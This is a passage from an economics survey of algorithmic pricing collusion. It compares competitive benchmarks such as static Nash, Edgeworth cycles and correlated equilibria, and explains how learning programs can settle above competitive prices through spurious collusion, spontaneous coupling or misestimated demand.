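Klein does not use the static Nash price at all, because he considers it unlikely that rival programs change their prices at exactly the same moment. He instead uses Maskin and Tirole's 1988 model, in which two sellers take turns setting prices and each price stands for two periods. A seller's strategy depends only on the rival's current price. Klein writes that the competitive benchmark in this setting "is not trivial".

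Patient sellers, however, have good reason to leave a price of zero. A seller whose rival charges zero earns nothing by also charging zero. If it jumps to a high price instead, it loses nothing now, and the rival can reply with a price slightly below the new one. Profits resume, and the seller that jumped gets its share on its next turn. Maskin and Tirole found two kinds of equilibrium for sufficiently patient sellers. In one, both hold a fixed price because each expects the other to respond to a price cut by undercutting it, but not to follow a price increase. In the other, prices move in Edgeworth cycles.

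Klein takes the most competitive of these cycles as his benchmark. With seven prices, it works as follows:

1. One seller raises its price to 4/6, one step above the monopoly price. Its rival is still at zero, so nobody earns anything.
2. The rival moves to 3/6 and serves the whole market, for a profit of 0.250.
3. The first seller undercuts to 2/6 and earns 0.222.
4. The rival undercuts to 1/6 and earns 0.139.
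5. The first seller drops to zero, and nobody earns anything until the cycle restarts.

Total profit is 0.611 over five periods, or 0.061 per seller per period. As the price steps become smaller, this average rises to about 0.083, two-thirds of the monopoly profit. The choice of benchmark can therefore have a large effect on a score. With very small steps, two sellers who each earn 0.100 score 0.80 if zero on the scale is the profit from pricing at cost, and 0.40 if zero is the average profit over the cycle.

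Klein describes the cycle as the more conservative benchmark because it is higher than the static one, but with seven prices this is true only compared with a price of zero. The cycle brings less than the 0.069 that sellers earn when both charge 1/6, one step above zero. With nine or more evenly spaced prices that include the monopoly price, the cycle benchmark is the higher one. Klein counts a run as a collusive equilibrium if profits exceed the benchmark and neither seller could do better against the other's strategy. With seven prices, two sellers who always charged 1/6 would meet both conditions, even though Klein lists this as a static Nash outcome. This does not undermine Klein's main finding, because 241 of the 667 runs in 1,000 that he counted as collusive equilibria reached the monopoly profit, which is far above every candidate benchmark.

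If a cycle can be the competitive outcome, observed cycles are hard to interpret. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) argues that cycles with high average prices are evidence of collusion between the people who design the programs, because designers who each maximized their own payoff would choose learning settings that are not well suited to cycles. The evidence comes from congestion games, where the aim is to reduce travel times, and it applies to pricing only if the same kind of learning is relevant there. Klein's programs also fell into cycles, although no rival designers had negotiated their settings. A cycle is therefore weak evidence of an agreement between designers unless we know something about how they chose the settings.

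#### The order of moves in the example market

A simpler sequential game shows how much the order of moves matters in the example market. Suppose A announces its price for the day and B then sets its own. A knows that B will partly match a price increase, so A charges about 1.64 and B about 1.54. A earns 0.237 and B earns 0.294, both more than the 0.223 earned at the static Nash price. The sellers meet only once, so neither can punish the other. Their profit gain is 0.37 when measured from the static Nash price, but zero when measured from the equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

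Calvano and colleagues doubt that models with turn-taking fit software. Programs can change prices very quickly, so a seller is hardly bound to the price it has just announced, and assuming that it is bound may itself make coordination easier. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* studies cases between simultaneous pricing and turn-taking by having sellers update at random moments and varying how often the updates coincide. It uses the static Nash price as the benchmark throughout, which makes the results comparable. But when a seller can see its rival's current price and then keeps its own price until the next update, the game resembles turn-taking, and the static Nash price may be too low a benchmark. Programs with this information kept a high profit gain even when they never updated together, and some of that gain could come from the order of moves.

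Matching the benchmark to the game defeats the benchmark's purpose if taken to its limit. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers who choose programs instead of prices. Each program responds quickly to the rival's price, and the sellers can replace their programs only at random times. With two possible prices and standard profit functions, monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome. With more prices, both sellers earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. If the equilibrium of this game were the benchmark, a measure of collusion could give monopoly pricing a score of zero.

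The choice of benchmark therefore depends on what a researcher wants to compare. Researchers who want to measure how fast pricing software affects buyers need a benchmark that leaves the software out, as the static Nash price does. If they want to know whether sellers are doing more than responding sensibly to the rules of their market, the benchmark has to include those rules.

### The case for correlated equilibrium

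One of Hartline's two objections to Nash equilibrium as a general standard is computational. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable amount of time. Firms and their programs also use some procedure to turn information into decisions, so they cannot be expected to find one in general either. Nash equilibrium is therefore a poor test of whether sellers compete, because they may be unable to reach it.

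The other reason concerns what the sellers know. If two umbrella sellers each buy a weather forecast, their prices will rise and fall together even though they have not communicated. A Nash equilibrium of the game without forecasts cannot account for this, because it treats the sellers' choices as independent. An outside observer usually does not know what each seller knows. Hartline points out that the equilibria for every possible kind of private information together form the set of correlated equilibria, in a version that also allows for uncertainty about demand.

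A made-up example shows how a correlated equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium. Every week, two shops each decide whether to hold a sale. Each cell gives the profit of A and then of B:

| | B holds a sale | B keeps its regular price |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds a sale** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **A keeps its regular price** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

In two Nash equilibria, one shop always holds the sale and the other never does. In a third, each shop decides by its own coin toss, and each earns 2.5 on average. Suppose instead that both shops see the same coin toss, and A holds a sale on heads and B on tails. Neither shop gains by deviating, because the shop whose turn it is earns 5 and would earn 4 without a sale, while the other earns 1 and would earn 0 if it also held a sale. This is a correlated equilibrium in which each shop earns 3 on average.

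Using correlated equilibrium as the benchmark can also be more lenient towards sellers. Suppose a mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: only A holds a sale, only B does, or neither does. Each shop hears only its own instruction. Following it is still a best reply, and each shop earns about 3.33 on average, more than the two shops' average in any Nash equilibrium. Buyers find no sale in a third of the weeks, compared with a quarter when each shop decides by its own coin toss.

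Programs reach a correlated equilibrium if they all keep their swap regret low. Simple algorithms can do this whatever their rivals do, so a seller can meet the standard on its own. Applying the standard to each seller separately also changes the result for the game in which A announces its price first. B passes because its price is a best reply to A's. A fails because it earned 0.237 at a price of 1.64 and could have earned about 0.253 by charging 1.50 against B's price of 1.54. Hartline calls such a leader's behavior non-competitive but leaves open whether it is collusion, because a leader with a clever plan cannot be distinguished from a seller who charges a high price out of ignorance.

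An even weaker standard would require only low external regret, measured against the best single price. Play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues tested which prices this allows in two markets with nine permitted prices and no costs. Every coarse correlated equilibrium stayed near the Nash price when demand shifted gradually between the sellers, but when the cheaper seller took the whole market, some included prices that are worse for a seller than another permitted price, whatever the rival does. Hartline adds that a rival can steer a program with low external regret towards outcomes bad for buyers, which low swap regret prevents.

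In the main example market, static Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium give the same benchmark, a price of 1.473 for both sellers. Bichler and colleagues draw on older results showing that repeatedly removing inferior prices leaves only the static Nash price in this market. Every correlated equilibrium has to survive the same process, so no other correlated equilibrium exists. Markets where the cheaper seller gets all the sales also have a unique correlated equilibrium in the standard continuous model. The two standards can give different benchmarks when there are several equilibria or when sellers have private information.

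### Equilibria without valuable information

The shared coin in the shop example is worth something to the shops. If A ignored it and did the same thing every week while B kept following it, A would earn 2.5 whichever action it chose, instead of 3. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether programs can learn to compete without creating information of this kind. They define an information-value-free equilibrium as a correlated equilibrium in which every player has some fixed action a* that would do at least as well:

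average profit in the equilibrium ≤ average profit from always playing a*

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition because the players choose independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from its own. The new set therefore lies between the Nash equilibria and the correlated equilibria.

A negative result from July 2026 shows that for any algorithm that achieves low swap regret against a "smooth" learner, there are games in which the record of play stays a fixed distance away from every information-value-free equilibrium, and so from every Nash equilibrium. A smooth learner shifts only gradually between actions when their payoffs are very close. Several standard algorithms are smooth in this sense.

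The core of the proof fits into 100 rounds with three actions. The payoffs change halfway through, and the player does not know this in advance:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 50 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 51 to 100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Assume for simplicity that the player's swap regret must be zero or less. In the first half it has to play action 1, because the payoffs might never change and any other choice would then cause regret. This earns 25. In the second half it can play action 1 at most 25 times. After that, its total from action 1 would be negative, and it would regret not having played action 3 in the rounds where it played action 1. It cannot play action 3 in the second half, since action 2 would have earned more. So it plays action 2 at least 25 times, and its total profit is at least 25.

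Playing action 1 every round would have earned −25 over the 100 rounds, and playing action 2 or action 3 every round would have earned zero. The player beats every fixed action by at least 0.25 per round because its switch from action 1 to action 2 carries information about which half it is in. In the full proof, a smooth learner that drifts slowly from one action to another replaces the changing payoffs.

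Hartline and colleagues conclude that the result is evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the standard in algorithmic markets in general. The theorem shows that a program can respond well to all the information in its own record and still fail to approach a Nash equilibrium, and it would be a mistake to call every such failure collusion. But the argument depends on games constructed to be difficult, with payoffs tailored to the number of rounds, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that such games may not be representative. The games are also not pricing games, so the theorem does not show that learning leads to high prices.

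The theorem left open whether learners that change course abruptly could do better. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, September 2026) largely settles this question. It proves that finding even a rough approximation of an information-value-free equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, both in games with many players and in two-player games where each player has private information. It also proves that in the many-player case, any method needs a number of payoff checks that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if a central computer with unlimited power runs it.

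The proof uses a game in which one player earns more the closer its number is to the other player's number. A player with low swap regret must choose its best guess given the signal it receives. If the signal has no value, that guess can hardly be better than the best guess without a signal, so the player's number must stay almost constant. The players' choices are then nearly independent and close to a Nash equilibrium. A method that quickly found an equilibrium with low swap regret and signals of no value would therefore also find one close to a Nash equilibrium.

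The difficulty disappears in small games whose payoffs can all be written down, because a computer can try every combination of fixed actions. It also largely disappears if low external regret replaces low swap regret. Anagnostides and Zheng show that some standard algorithms then reach an approximate equilibrium without valuable information. One family of these algorithms also stops using any action that is worse than some other action whatever the rival does, which matters for prices.

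### Where learning does reach the Nash price

Bichler and colleagues defend the static Nash price as the competitive benchmark for simple pricing games. They prove that "mean-based" algorithms converge to the static Nash price, or to prices next to it, in markets where sellers are alike and choose from a list of prices. A mean-based algorithm almost never chooses a price whose average past profit is clearly below that of another price. Several common methods are mean-based, including Exp3, which needs only the profit from the price it has just charged. The proof covers three standard models of demand, including the one in the example market.

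The 15-price list from the example market shows why. The best reply to a rival charging the highest permitted price, 1.97, is 1.66, and any price above 1.66 earns less than 1.66 whatever the rival charges. Once both programs have learned this, neither charges more than 1.66. The best reply to 1.66 is 1.544, and once neither charges more than that, the best reply to 1.544 is 1.505. The same reasoning rules out the lowest price, 1.428, which leaves only 1.466 and 1.505, the two equilibria found earlier. The programs don't have to know the demand formula or each other's costs, because they gradually learn which prices are inferior from their lower average profits.

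*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for Q-learning programs that do not remember past prices. If these programs update their estimates for every price after each period, not just the one they charged, they can settle permanently only at the Nash equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues also list auctions and price competition among the games in which certain algorithms provably reach a Nash equilibrium, so their impossibility theorem does not conflict with these results.

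With two similar sellers and stable demand, ordinary learning programs can therefore reach the static Nash price, and a program whose prices stay well above it needs an explanation. The guarantee does not cover every algorithm, even in these markets. Bichler and colleagues observed lasting high prices when all sellers ran the same version of certain methods, including one called UCB, which favors prices that could still turn out to be the best. When they paired different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the Nash level.

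## Can algorithms price above the benchmark because they have learned badly?

A program reaches the static Nash price only if it learns which prices earn less. Otherwise, it can keep charging a high price even though a lower one would be more profitable. When both sellers' programs make this mistake, prices stay above the benchmark even though neither program would retaliate against a price cut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, the programs keep prices high because a cut would bring punishment.

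The clearest cases of bad learning involve programs that cannot collude in the strategy-based sense, because they have no memory of past prices or give no weight to future profit. Their only equilibrium is the one-off equilibrium, repeated every period. If they still settle on high prices, they are failing to maximize their own profit.

### Memoryless firms that restrict output

Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, simulated firms that choose quantities instead of prices. The market price is 40 minus total output, so the firms can raise it by producing less. Each unit costs 4 to produce. In each of a million periods, every firm uses Q-learning to choose a whole number of units from 0 to 40. The probability that it chooses a given output is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is its estimate of that output's value. The number β starts at 1,000, which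 makes the choice almost random, and shrinks to about 0.05, which makes the firm nearly always choose the output with the highest estimate.

Waltman's thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives the average joint outputs for three kinds of firm over 100 runs at a learning rate of 0.5. A monopoly would produce 18.

| Number of firms | Static Nash output | No memory | Memory, no patience | Memory and patience |
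|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

Firms without memory produced less than far-sighted firms in markets with four or five firms, the same amount in markets with three, and more in markets with two or six. Firms that could not threaten each other thus restricted output about as much as firms that could. The profit gain of the memoryless firms was 0.74 with two firms and 0.83 with six, although economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of firms grows. Waltman calls this somewhat counterintuitive and notes that people in laboratory experiments usually produce close to the Nash quantity once there are more than two firms.

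Waltman and Kaymak explain the result with a version in which two firms choose between only two outputs. Suppose these are 12 units, which is the Nash output, and 10 units. If both firms produce 12, each earns 144, and if both produce 10, each earns 160. If they differ, the firm that produces 12 earns 168 and the other earns 140. Each firm therefore earns more by producing 12, whatever its rival does.

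While both firms produce 10, their estimates are about 160 for 10 units and 144 for 12 units, a gap of 16. While both produce 12, the gap is at most about 4. With β at 2, a firm experiments with the output that has the lower estimate in about 12% of periods if the gap is 4, but in only 0.03% if it is 16. The firms stop producing 10 only after at least one of them has experimented, which happens about once in 1,500 periods. They can stop producing 12 when both experiment in the same period, which happens about once in 70 periods. They therefore produce 10 most of the time. Waltman and Kaymak prove that the share of time spent at 10 approaches 100% as β approaches zero, if the learning rate is high enough (above 0.2 in this example).

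The result depends on the link between experiments and estimates. If each firm experimented in a fixed 1% of periods, periods with one firm experimenting would be about 200 times as common as periods with both experimenting, and the firms would mostly produce 12. Calvano and colleagues attribute the original result to a schedule that reduced experimentation too quickly for the firms to learn. That may explain part of what happened in the full simulation, but it cannot explain the theorem, which concerns the firms' behavior over unlimited time at a given β.

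### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Sellers can also make a lasting mistake when they estimate demand. In 2015, Cooper and co-authors studied two sellers who ignore each other's prices, a case that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* takes up again. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, and then charges the price that would maximize its revenue if the line were correct. In one of the markets that the 2026 paper simulates, there are no costs and A's average sales are

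q_A = 2.5 − p_A + 0.4 × p_B

The static Nash price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Suppose the two prices have always been equal. Whenever A raised its price by 1, B's price also rose by 1, so A's sales fell by 0.6 instead of 1. The line that fits A's data is 2.5 − 0.6 × p_A, and the best price on that line is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08. Two sellers who each ignore the other can therefore arrive at the monopoly price.

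More generally, let r be the average change in the rival's price for each unit of change in a seller's own price. If r is the same for both sellers, they settle at

2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4 × r)

This is the static Nash price when r is 0 and the monopoly price when r is 1. A negative r gives a price below the static Nash price, so the error does not always hurt buyers. Cooper and co-authors found a continuum of prices at which such sellers could settle. At a price of 2.08, each seller earns 2.60 and could earn 2.78 by charging 1.67, but its fitted line does not show this.

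### How programs experiment

In their 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues tested whether such mistakes depend on how a program experiments. Two sellers offer identical products at a unit cost of 1. Buyers all choose the cheaper seller and will pay up to 2, so the monopoly price is 2. The Q-learning programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices. The lowest two are below cost, and the highest is above 2. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and averaged the results.

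They compared random exploration with optimistic starting values. In random exploration, the method used in the 2020 experiment, a program sometimes chooses a price at random, and does so less often over time. Its starting estimate for each price is the average profit that the price would earn against a rival choosing at random. With optimistic starting values, a program always charges the price with the highest estimate, but every estimate starts above anything the price can really earn. Trying a price lowers its estimate, so the program moves on to another price, and continues until its estimates are in line with actual profits.

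Without memory, the programs that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, and never more than one step higher. That was the lowest permitted price above cost, and the competitive outcome on this list of prices. When the researchers allowed 100 prices, the final price was almost indistinguishable from cost. The programs with optimistic starting values ended well above cost. In mixtures of the two methods, the more the programs explored at random, the closer prices were to cost.

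A program can get stuck at a price even when a lower one would earn more. Suppose both sellers charge 1.50 and each earns 0.25. One of them could win all the buyers and earn 0.41 by charging 1.41, the next price down. But if its program tried 1.41 only in periods when the rival was charging less, it earned nothing each time, and its estimate of what 1.41 earns may have dropped below 0.25. A program that always chooses the price with the highest estimate will then never try 1.41 again. Sutton and Barto, in a textbook that Calvano and colleagues cite, warn against optimistic starting values in changing environments, and a market with another learning program is such an environment.

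Calvano and colleagues then gave the programs a one-period memory and varied the discount factor. With optimistic starting values, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero. With random exploration, impatient programs priced competitively, and prices rose only as the discount factor increased. The most patient programs earned more than 80% of monopoly profit.

These controls support the claim that the high prices in the 2020 experiment were not simply the result of a failure to learn. The control without memory is the weaker of the two, because a memoryless program has only 15 estimates to learn, while a program that remembers the last pair of prices has 3,375. The impatient programs with memory also had 3,375 estimates to learn and still found the competitive price. But their task was easier than that of the patient programs, whose estimates depend on other estimates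 that are still changing. Their success does not guarantee that the patient programs also learned well, so the test with a forced price cut is still needed.

### Updating one estimate or all of them

Calvano and colleagues took the optimistic starting values from simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in which each unit costs 2, buyers pay up to 10, and the sellers choose among 100 prices. Asker and co-authors found large margins both for programs without memory and for programs that give no weight to future profits. But margins were large only with "asynchronous" programs, which update only the estimate for the price they have just charged. "Synchronous" programs, which also update the estimates for all other prices using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price, charged competitive prices.

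Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain the difference with a market that has only two permitted prices, 2 and 0.5. There are no costs, total sales are 3 minus the lower price, and the sellers share the market if their prices are equal. Each cell gives the profit of A and then of B:

| | B charges 2 | B charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
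| **A charges 0.5** | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

An individual seller always does better by charging the low price, 0.5, than the high price, 2. Suppose that two asynchronous programs always charge the price with the higher estimate, and that both start with an estimate of 3 for the low price and 2 for the high one. They charge the low price and earn 0.625, so its estimate falls. Once it is below 2, both switch to the high price and earn 1, which lowers that estimate too. The programs switch back and forth while both estimates fall. Because they always charge the high price at the same time and earn 1 from it, its estimate never falls below 1. Once the estimate for the low price is below 1, both programs charge the high price from then on.

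A synchronous program cannot get stuck at a price of 2. While both sellers charge 2, it records that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, so it soon switches to 0.5. Once both charge 0.5, it does not switch back, because it records that 2 would have earned nothing.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general version for programs that experiment a little. If a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, it learns to choose any action that is best whatever the others do. In the market with 100 prices, two such programs can settle only at 2.03 or 2.13, the two static Nash prices on the list. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, which the previous section described, reached a similar conclusion.

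However, a program needs the demand function and the rival's price to calculate what other prices would have earned. Bichler and colleagues point out that sellers on large platforms often lack this information. And synchronous updating prevents only spurious collusion. According to Calvano and colleagues, Asker and co-authors still found genuine collusion among synchronous programs that had memory and placed a high weight on future profits.

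### How two programs become coupled

The two asynchronous programs in the last example never experimented after the start, but Banchio and Mantegazza show that programs can make the same mistake even if they experiment at random forever. In their main example, Alice and Bob each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. With g at 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both contribute and $2.00 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Contributing (cooperating) corresponds to charging a high price, and keeping the money (defecting) corresponds to undercutting. Each player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

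Alice and Bob leave the decision to Q-learning programs without memory. Each program takes a random action in 10% of rounds and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. Since half of the random actions coincide with the preferred one, the program takes its preferred action in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%. It therefore updates one estimate 19 times as often as the other. This leads to a cycle:

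1. Both programs prefer to cooperate. In the few rounds in which one of them defects, it usually gets 3.80 instead of 3.60, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises.
2. One program's estimate for defecting, say Alice's, overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it begins to defect regularly. Bob's program now gets only 1.80 for cooperating. It cooperates in most rounds, so its estimate for cooperating drops quickly, and it starts to defect as well.
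3. Both programs now get 2.00 in most rounds. They update the estimate for defecting in 95% of rounds, so it falls fast.
4. They update the estimate for cooperating in only 5% of rounds, so it still largely reflects the time when both cooperated. It soon exceeds the estimate for defecting, and both programs return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

Alice's program rarely learns how little it would get by cooperating while Bob's defects, because the two programs switch between cooperating and defecting at almost the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sets of estimates "spontaneous coupling". Neither program has any record of what the other did, although from outside the cycle looks like a price war that punishes a defector and then ends.

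To work out when coupling occurs, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random, step-by-step updates with smooth average movements, which they can describe with differential equations. The repeated cycle then shrinks to a single point where the estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal. This point exists only if the share of random actions is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Both programs learn to defect if the share of random actions is above a threshold, but below it they may learn to cooperate or defect, depending on their starting estimates. The threshold is about 10% when g is 1.1, 42% when g is 1.5 and 67% when g is 1.8. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set the share at 10% or less, so coupling is possible for most values of g. With g at 1.8 and 10% random actions, the formula implies that the programs estimate a higher payoff from cooperating about 99% of the time.

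The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. When their starting estimates differ, the system behaves chaotically, but the average rate of cooperation in simulations is similar. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend the analysis to programs that differ in how often they explore.

Banchio and Mantegazza consider coupling a form of collusion because the outcome looks the same as when sellers punish each other. Calvano and colleagues cite their work as an example of high prices without proper collusion. The two groups agree about the mechanism and disagree only about whether to define collusion by outcomes, as Banchio and Mantegazza do, or by strategies.

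### Sellers who overestimate how much the rival will follow

*Collusive Outcomes without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) studies two sellers, A and B, who know the demand function but not how the other sets its price. A's sales are 1 − p_A + 0.7 × p_B, B's follow the same pattern, and there are no costs. The static Nash price is 0.77 and the monopoly price is 1.67. The sellers care only about current profit, do not communicate, and add small independent random changes to their prices.

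Each seller uses least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, to estimate two models of its rival. In the constant model, the rival's price does not depend on the seller's price. In the reaction model, the rival's price changes by b whenever the seller's price changes by 1. The seller calculates the best price under each model and charges a weighted average of the two. Over time, it gives more weight to the model that has led to higher earnings.

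The sellers choose their prices independently, so b should be zero, and in the very long run the estimates do converge to zero. But now and then the random changes in the two prices happen to go in the same direction several times in a row, and the estimates of b rise. A seller whose rival seems to follow its price increases has less reason to fear losing customers, so it raises its price. The other seller does the same for the same reason. Their prices have now really moved together, which raises both estimates further. If both sellers have the same estimate and predict each other's price correctly on average, they charge

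1 / (1.3 − 0.7 × b)

The price is 0.77 when b is 0, 1.05 when b is 0.5 and 1.67 when b is 1. Prices climb to the monopoly price in only a few periods. They then stop rising, and the new data contain only the independent random changes. The estimates of b decline, one seller cuts its price sharply, and the other holds its price for a while before cutting even further. Both prices eventually return to about 0.77, until another coincidence starts the next climb.

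This mistake is closely related to the one Cooper and co-authors described. In both cases, two sellers' prices have moved together, and each seller draws the wrong conclusion about its own price. Cooper's sellers conclude that customers hardly respond to that price, while Cho and Williams's sellers conclude that the rival will follow it.

In simulations where both sellers used only the reaction model, each earned 0.68 on average, compared with 0.59 at the static Nash price. That is a profit gain of about 0.36, averaged over high and low periods. This did not happen when the sellers used only the constant model. The climbs become rarer when sellers give less weight to each new observation, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows.

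### Identical programs and unequal experiments

A program that experiments without randomness is especially prone to this kind of error if the rival uses the same program. The UCB method from the previous section, for example, adds a bonus to the estimate for each price it has seldom tried and charges the price with the highest total. In the extreme case, two identical copies with identical data choose the same price in every period. Each copy observes only what it earns when both charge the same price, never what it would earn by undercutting. Among the prices they can compare this way, the monopoly price is the most profitable.

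Noise in real data tends to make the two copies behave differently. Bichler and colleagues summarize simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) in which UCB programs came to test prices in a correlated way, and to charge high prices, when the noise in their profits was small enough. In Bichler and colleagues' own tests, UCB was the only one of four common methods that produced high prices against a copy of itself. The results varied unpredictably from run to run, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

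One of the methods that reached the Nash price in these tests was ε-greedy, which usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Banchio and Mantegazza's programs choose actions the same way, yet they become coupled. Bichler and colleagues note that memoryless Q-learning is essentially an ε-greedy method and that Lambin (2024) obtained high prices with it. The starting values and the payoffs may explain part of the difference. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, all estimates start above anything the programs can earn, and cooperation appears only when g is large enough. The name of a method is therefore not enough to predict whether it will lead to high prices.

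*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* also studies sellers who leave the rival out of their demand estimates, but adds random variation in demand and deliberate price experiments, which the model of Cooper and co-authors lacks. Prices converge to the static Nash price if the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, but can again settle at any of a continuum of levels if the experiments fade away. In most simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, prices ended above the static Nash price. They ended close to it when one seller experimented much more than the other.

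The ratio r from the earlier example helps to explain this. If A varies its price much more than B does, B's price changes are small compared with A's, so A's r is close to zero and its demand estimate is nearly right. A then sets a best reply to B's price, while B's estimate generally stays wrong. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rival. If both do this, they experiment permanently, and prices return to the competitive level. The experiments cost money, so both sellers earn slightly less than the static Nash profit.

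### Would firms drop a program that makes this mistake?

One objection is that firms would soon replace a program that misses profit. In the market with identical products, a seller who charges 1.50 could earn two-thirds more by lowering the price one step to 1.41. In the example market with different products, a seller who charges the monopoly price could earn 22% more by charging 1.66. A manager who tried a lower price for a day would notice such a difference, and so would a competitor with better software. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* supports this objection. When only some sellers include their rivals' prices in their demand estimates, those sellers earn more than the others. When sellers can choose whether to include them, each does better by including them whatever the others do, and prices then converge to the static Nash price.

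But a firm may not notice the mistake. It sees only the profit it earned, which is higher than under competition, and not the profit it would have earned at another price. Trying another price can also mislead it. In the game with g at 1.8, a player who switches to defecting gets about 3.80 a round instead of 3.60, but only until the rival's program adjusts. After that, both get about 2.00. If the trial lasts long enough to include those later rounds, the average makes cooperating look like the right choice.

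Firms may also profit from a shared mistake. Cho and Williams simulated all combinations of the two models of the rival. When both sellers used the reaction model, each earned 0.68. When one of them used the constant model instead, prices did not climb to the monopoly level, and each seller earned 0.59. A firm that dropped the reaction model on its own would therefore earn less. When the sellers chose between the models by comparing profits, they came to rely almost entirely on the reaction model.

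The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because they compare different things. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, the sellers who ignore their rivals experiment constantly, so their mistake lowers their own profits without raising prices. In the model of Cho and Williams, the mistake raises both sellers' profits, and one seller can end it for both. Competition for profit will therefore remove the first kind of mistake but may preserve the second. A manager who leaves the program uncorrected because they understand that correcting it would also lower the rival's price is no longer making a mistake.

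## Can optimising sellers exceed the benchmark without colluding?

A seller can deliberately keep its price above the benchmark because it has worked out how its rival will respond. Economists who define collusion by strategy have tended to recognize only two sources of lasting high prices: reward-punishment schemes and failures to maximize profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, constructs a case that fits neither.

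### A learner against a seller with random prices

Two sellers with no costs offer identical products. In each round, one buyer who will pay up to 1 takes the cheaper offer. If the sellers choose from 100 prices in steps of 0.01, no Nash equilibrium of a single round includes a price above 0.02, so the competitive benchmark is close to zero.

One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the static seller, draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner does. Suppose prices can take any value, and the static seller's price exceeds p with probability

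1/(e × p)

for every p from 1/e, which is about 0.37, up to 1. With the remaining probability, 1/e, the static seller charges exactly 1.

The learner sells whenever its price is the lower one. At a price of p it therefore earns p × 1/(e × p) on average, which is 1/e, or 0.37, for every price in the range. Since all these prices are equally good, it may as well charge just under 1. The static seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a price below that, and its average profit is

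∫ p × 1/(e × p²) dp, from 1/e to 1 = (1/e) × ln(e) = 1/e

Each seller earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average. The profit gain is also 0.74.

The numerical results in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* agree with this calculation. With 100 prices, each seller earns about 0.364, the buyer pays about 0.73, and every price from 0.36 to 0.98 is a best reply for the learner. The static seller's profit depends on which of these prices the learner picks, and would be only 0.11 if the learner charged 0.50. The static seller can make 0.98 the learner's only best reply by charging 0.99 slightly more often.

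The static seller cannot do better with another distribution. If it wants the learner to earn no more than v, its price can exceed p with probability at most v/p, since otherwise the learner would charge p and earn more than v. Using the full allowance at every price gives the static seller a profit of v × ln(1/v), which is highest when v is 1/e. But other values of v also lead to high prices:

| Lowest price of the static seller (v) | Learner's profit | Static seller's profit | Average price paid |
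|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Even a static seller who picks every price with equal probability raises the price the buyer pays. The learner's best reply is to charge 0.50. On average, the learner then earns 0.25, the static seller earns 0.125, and the buyer pays 0.375.

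The general theorem covers any rival that earns at least as much against the learner as it would by pricing uniformly at random. To earn c per round, the rival must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could therefore have earned at least c²/8 per round by charging c/2 throughout, even if it shared the sale whenever prices were equal. Because the learner has no regret, it must have earned about that much or more. Both sellers' profits therefore stay above some fixed level, however finely the price list is divided.

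That level may be low. The proof guarantees the rival less than 0.01 per round, which is below the highest competitive price on a list of 100 prices, although the direct calculation for uniform pricing gives 0.125. The theorem therefore shows that prices stay away from zero under a wide range of behavior. The "near monopoly" prices come from the best static distribution and were found numerically, for lists of up to 200 prices.

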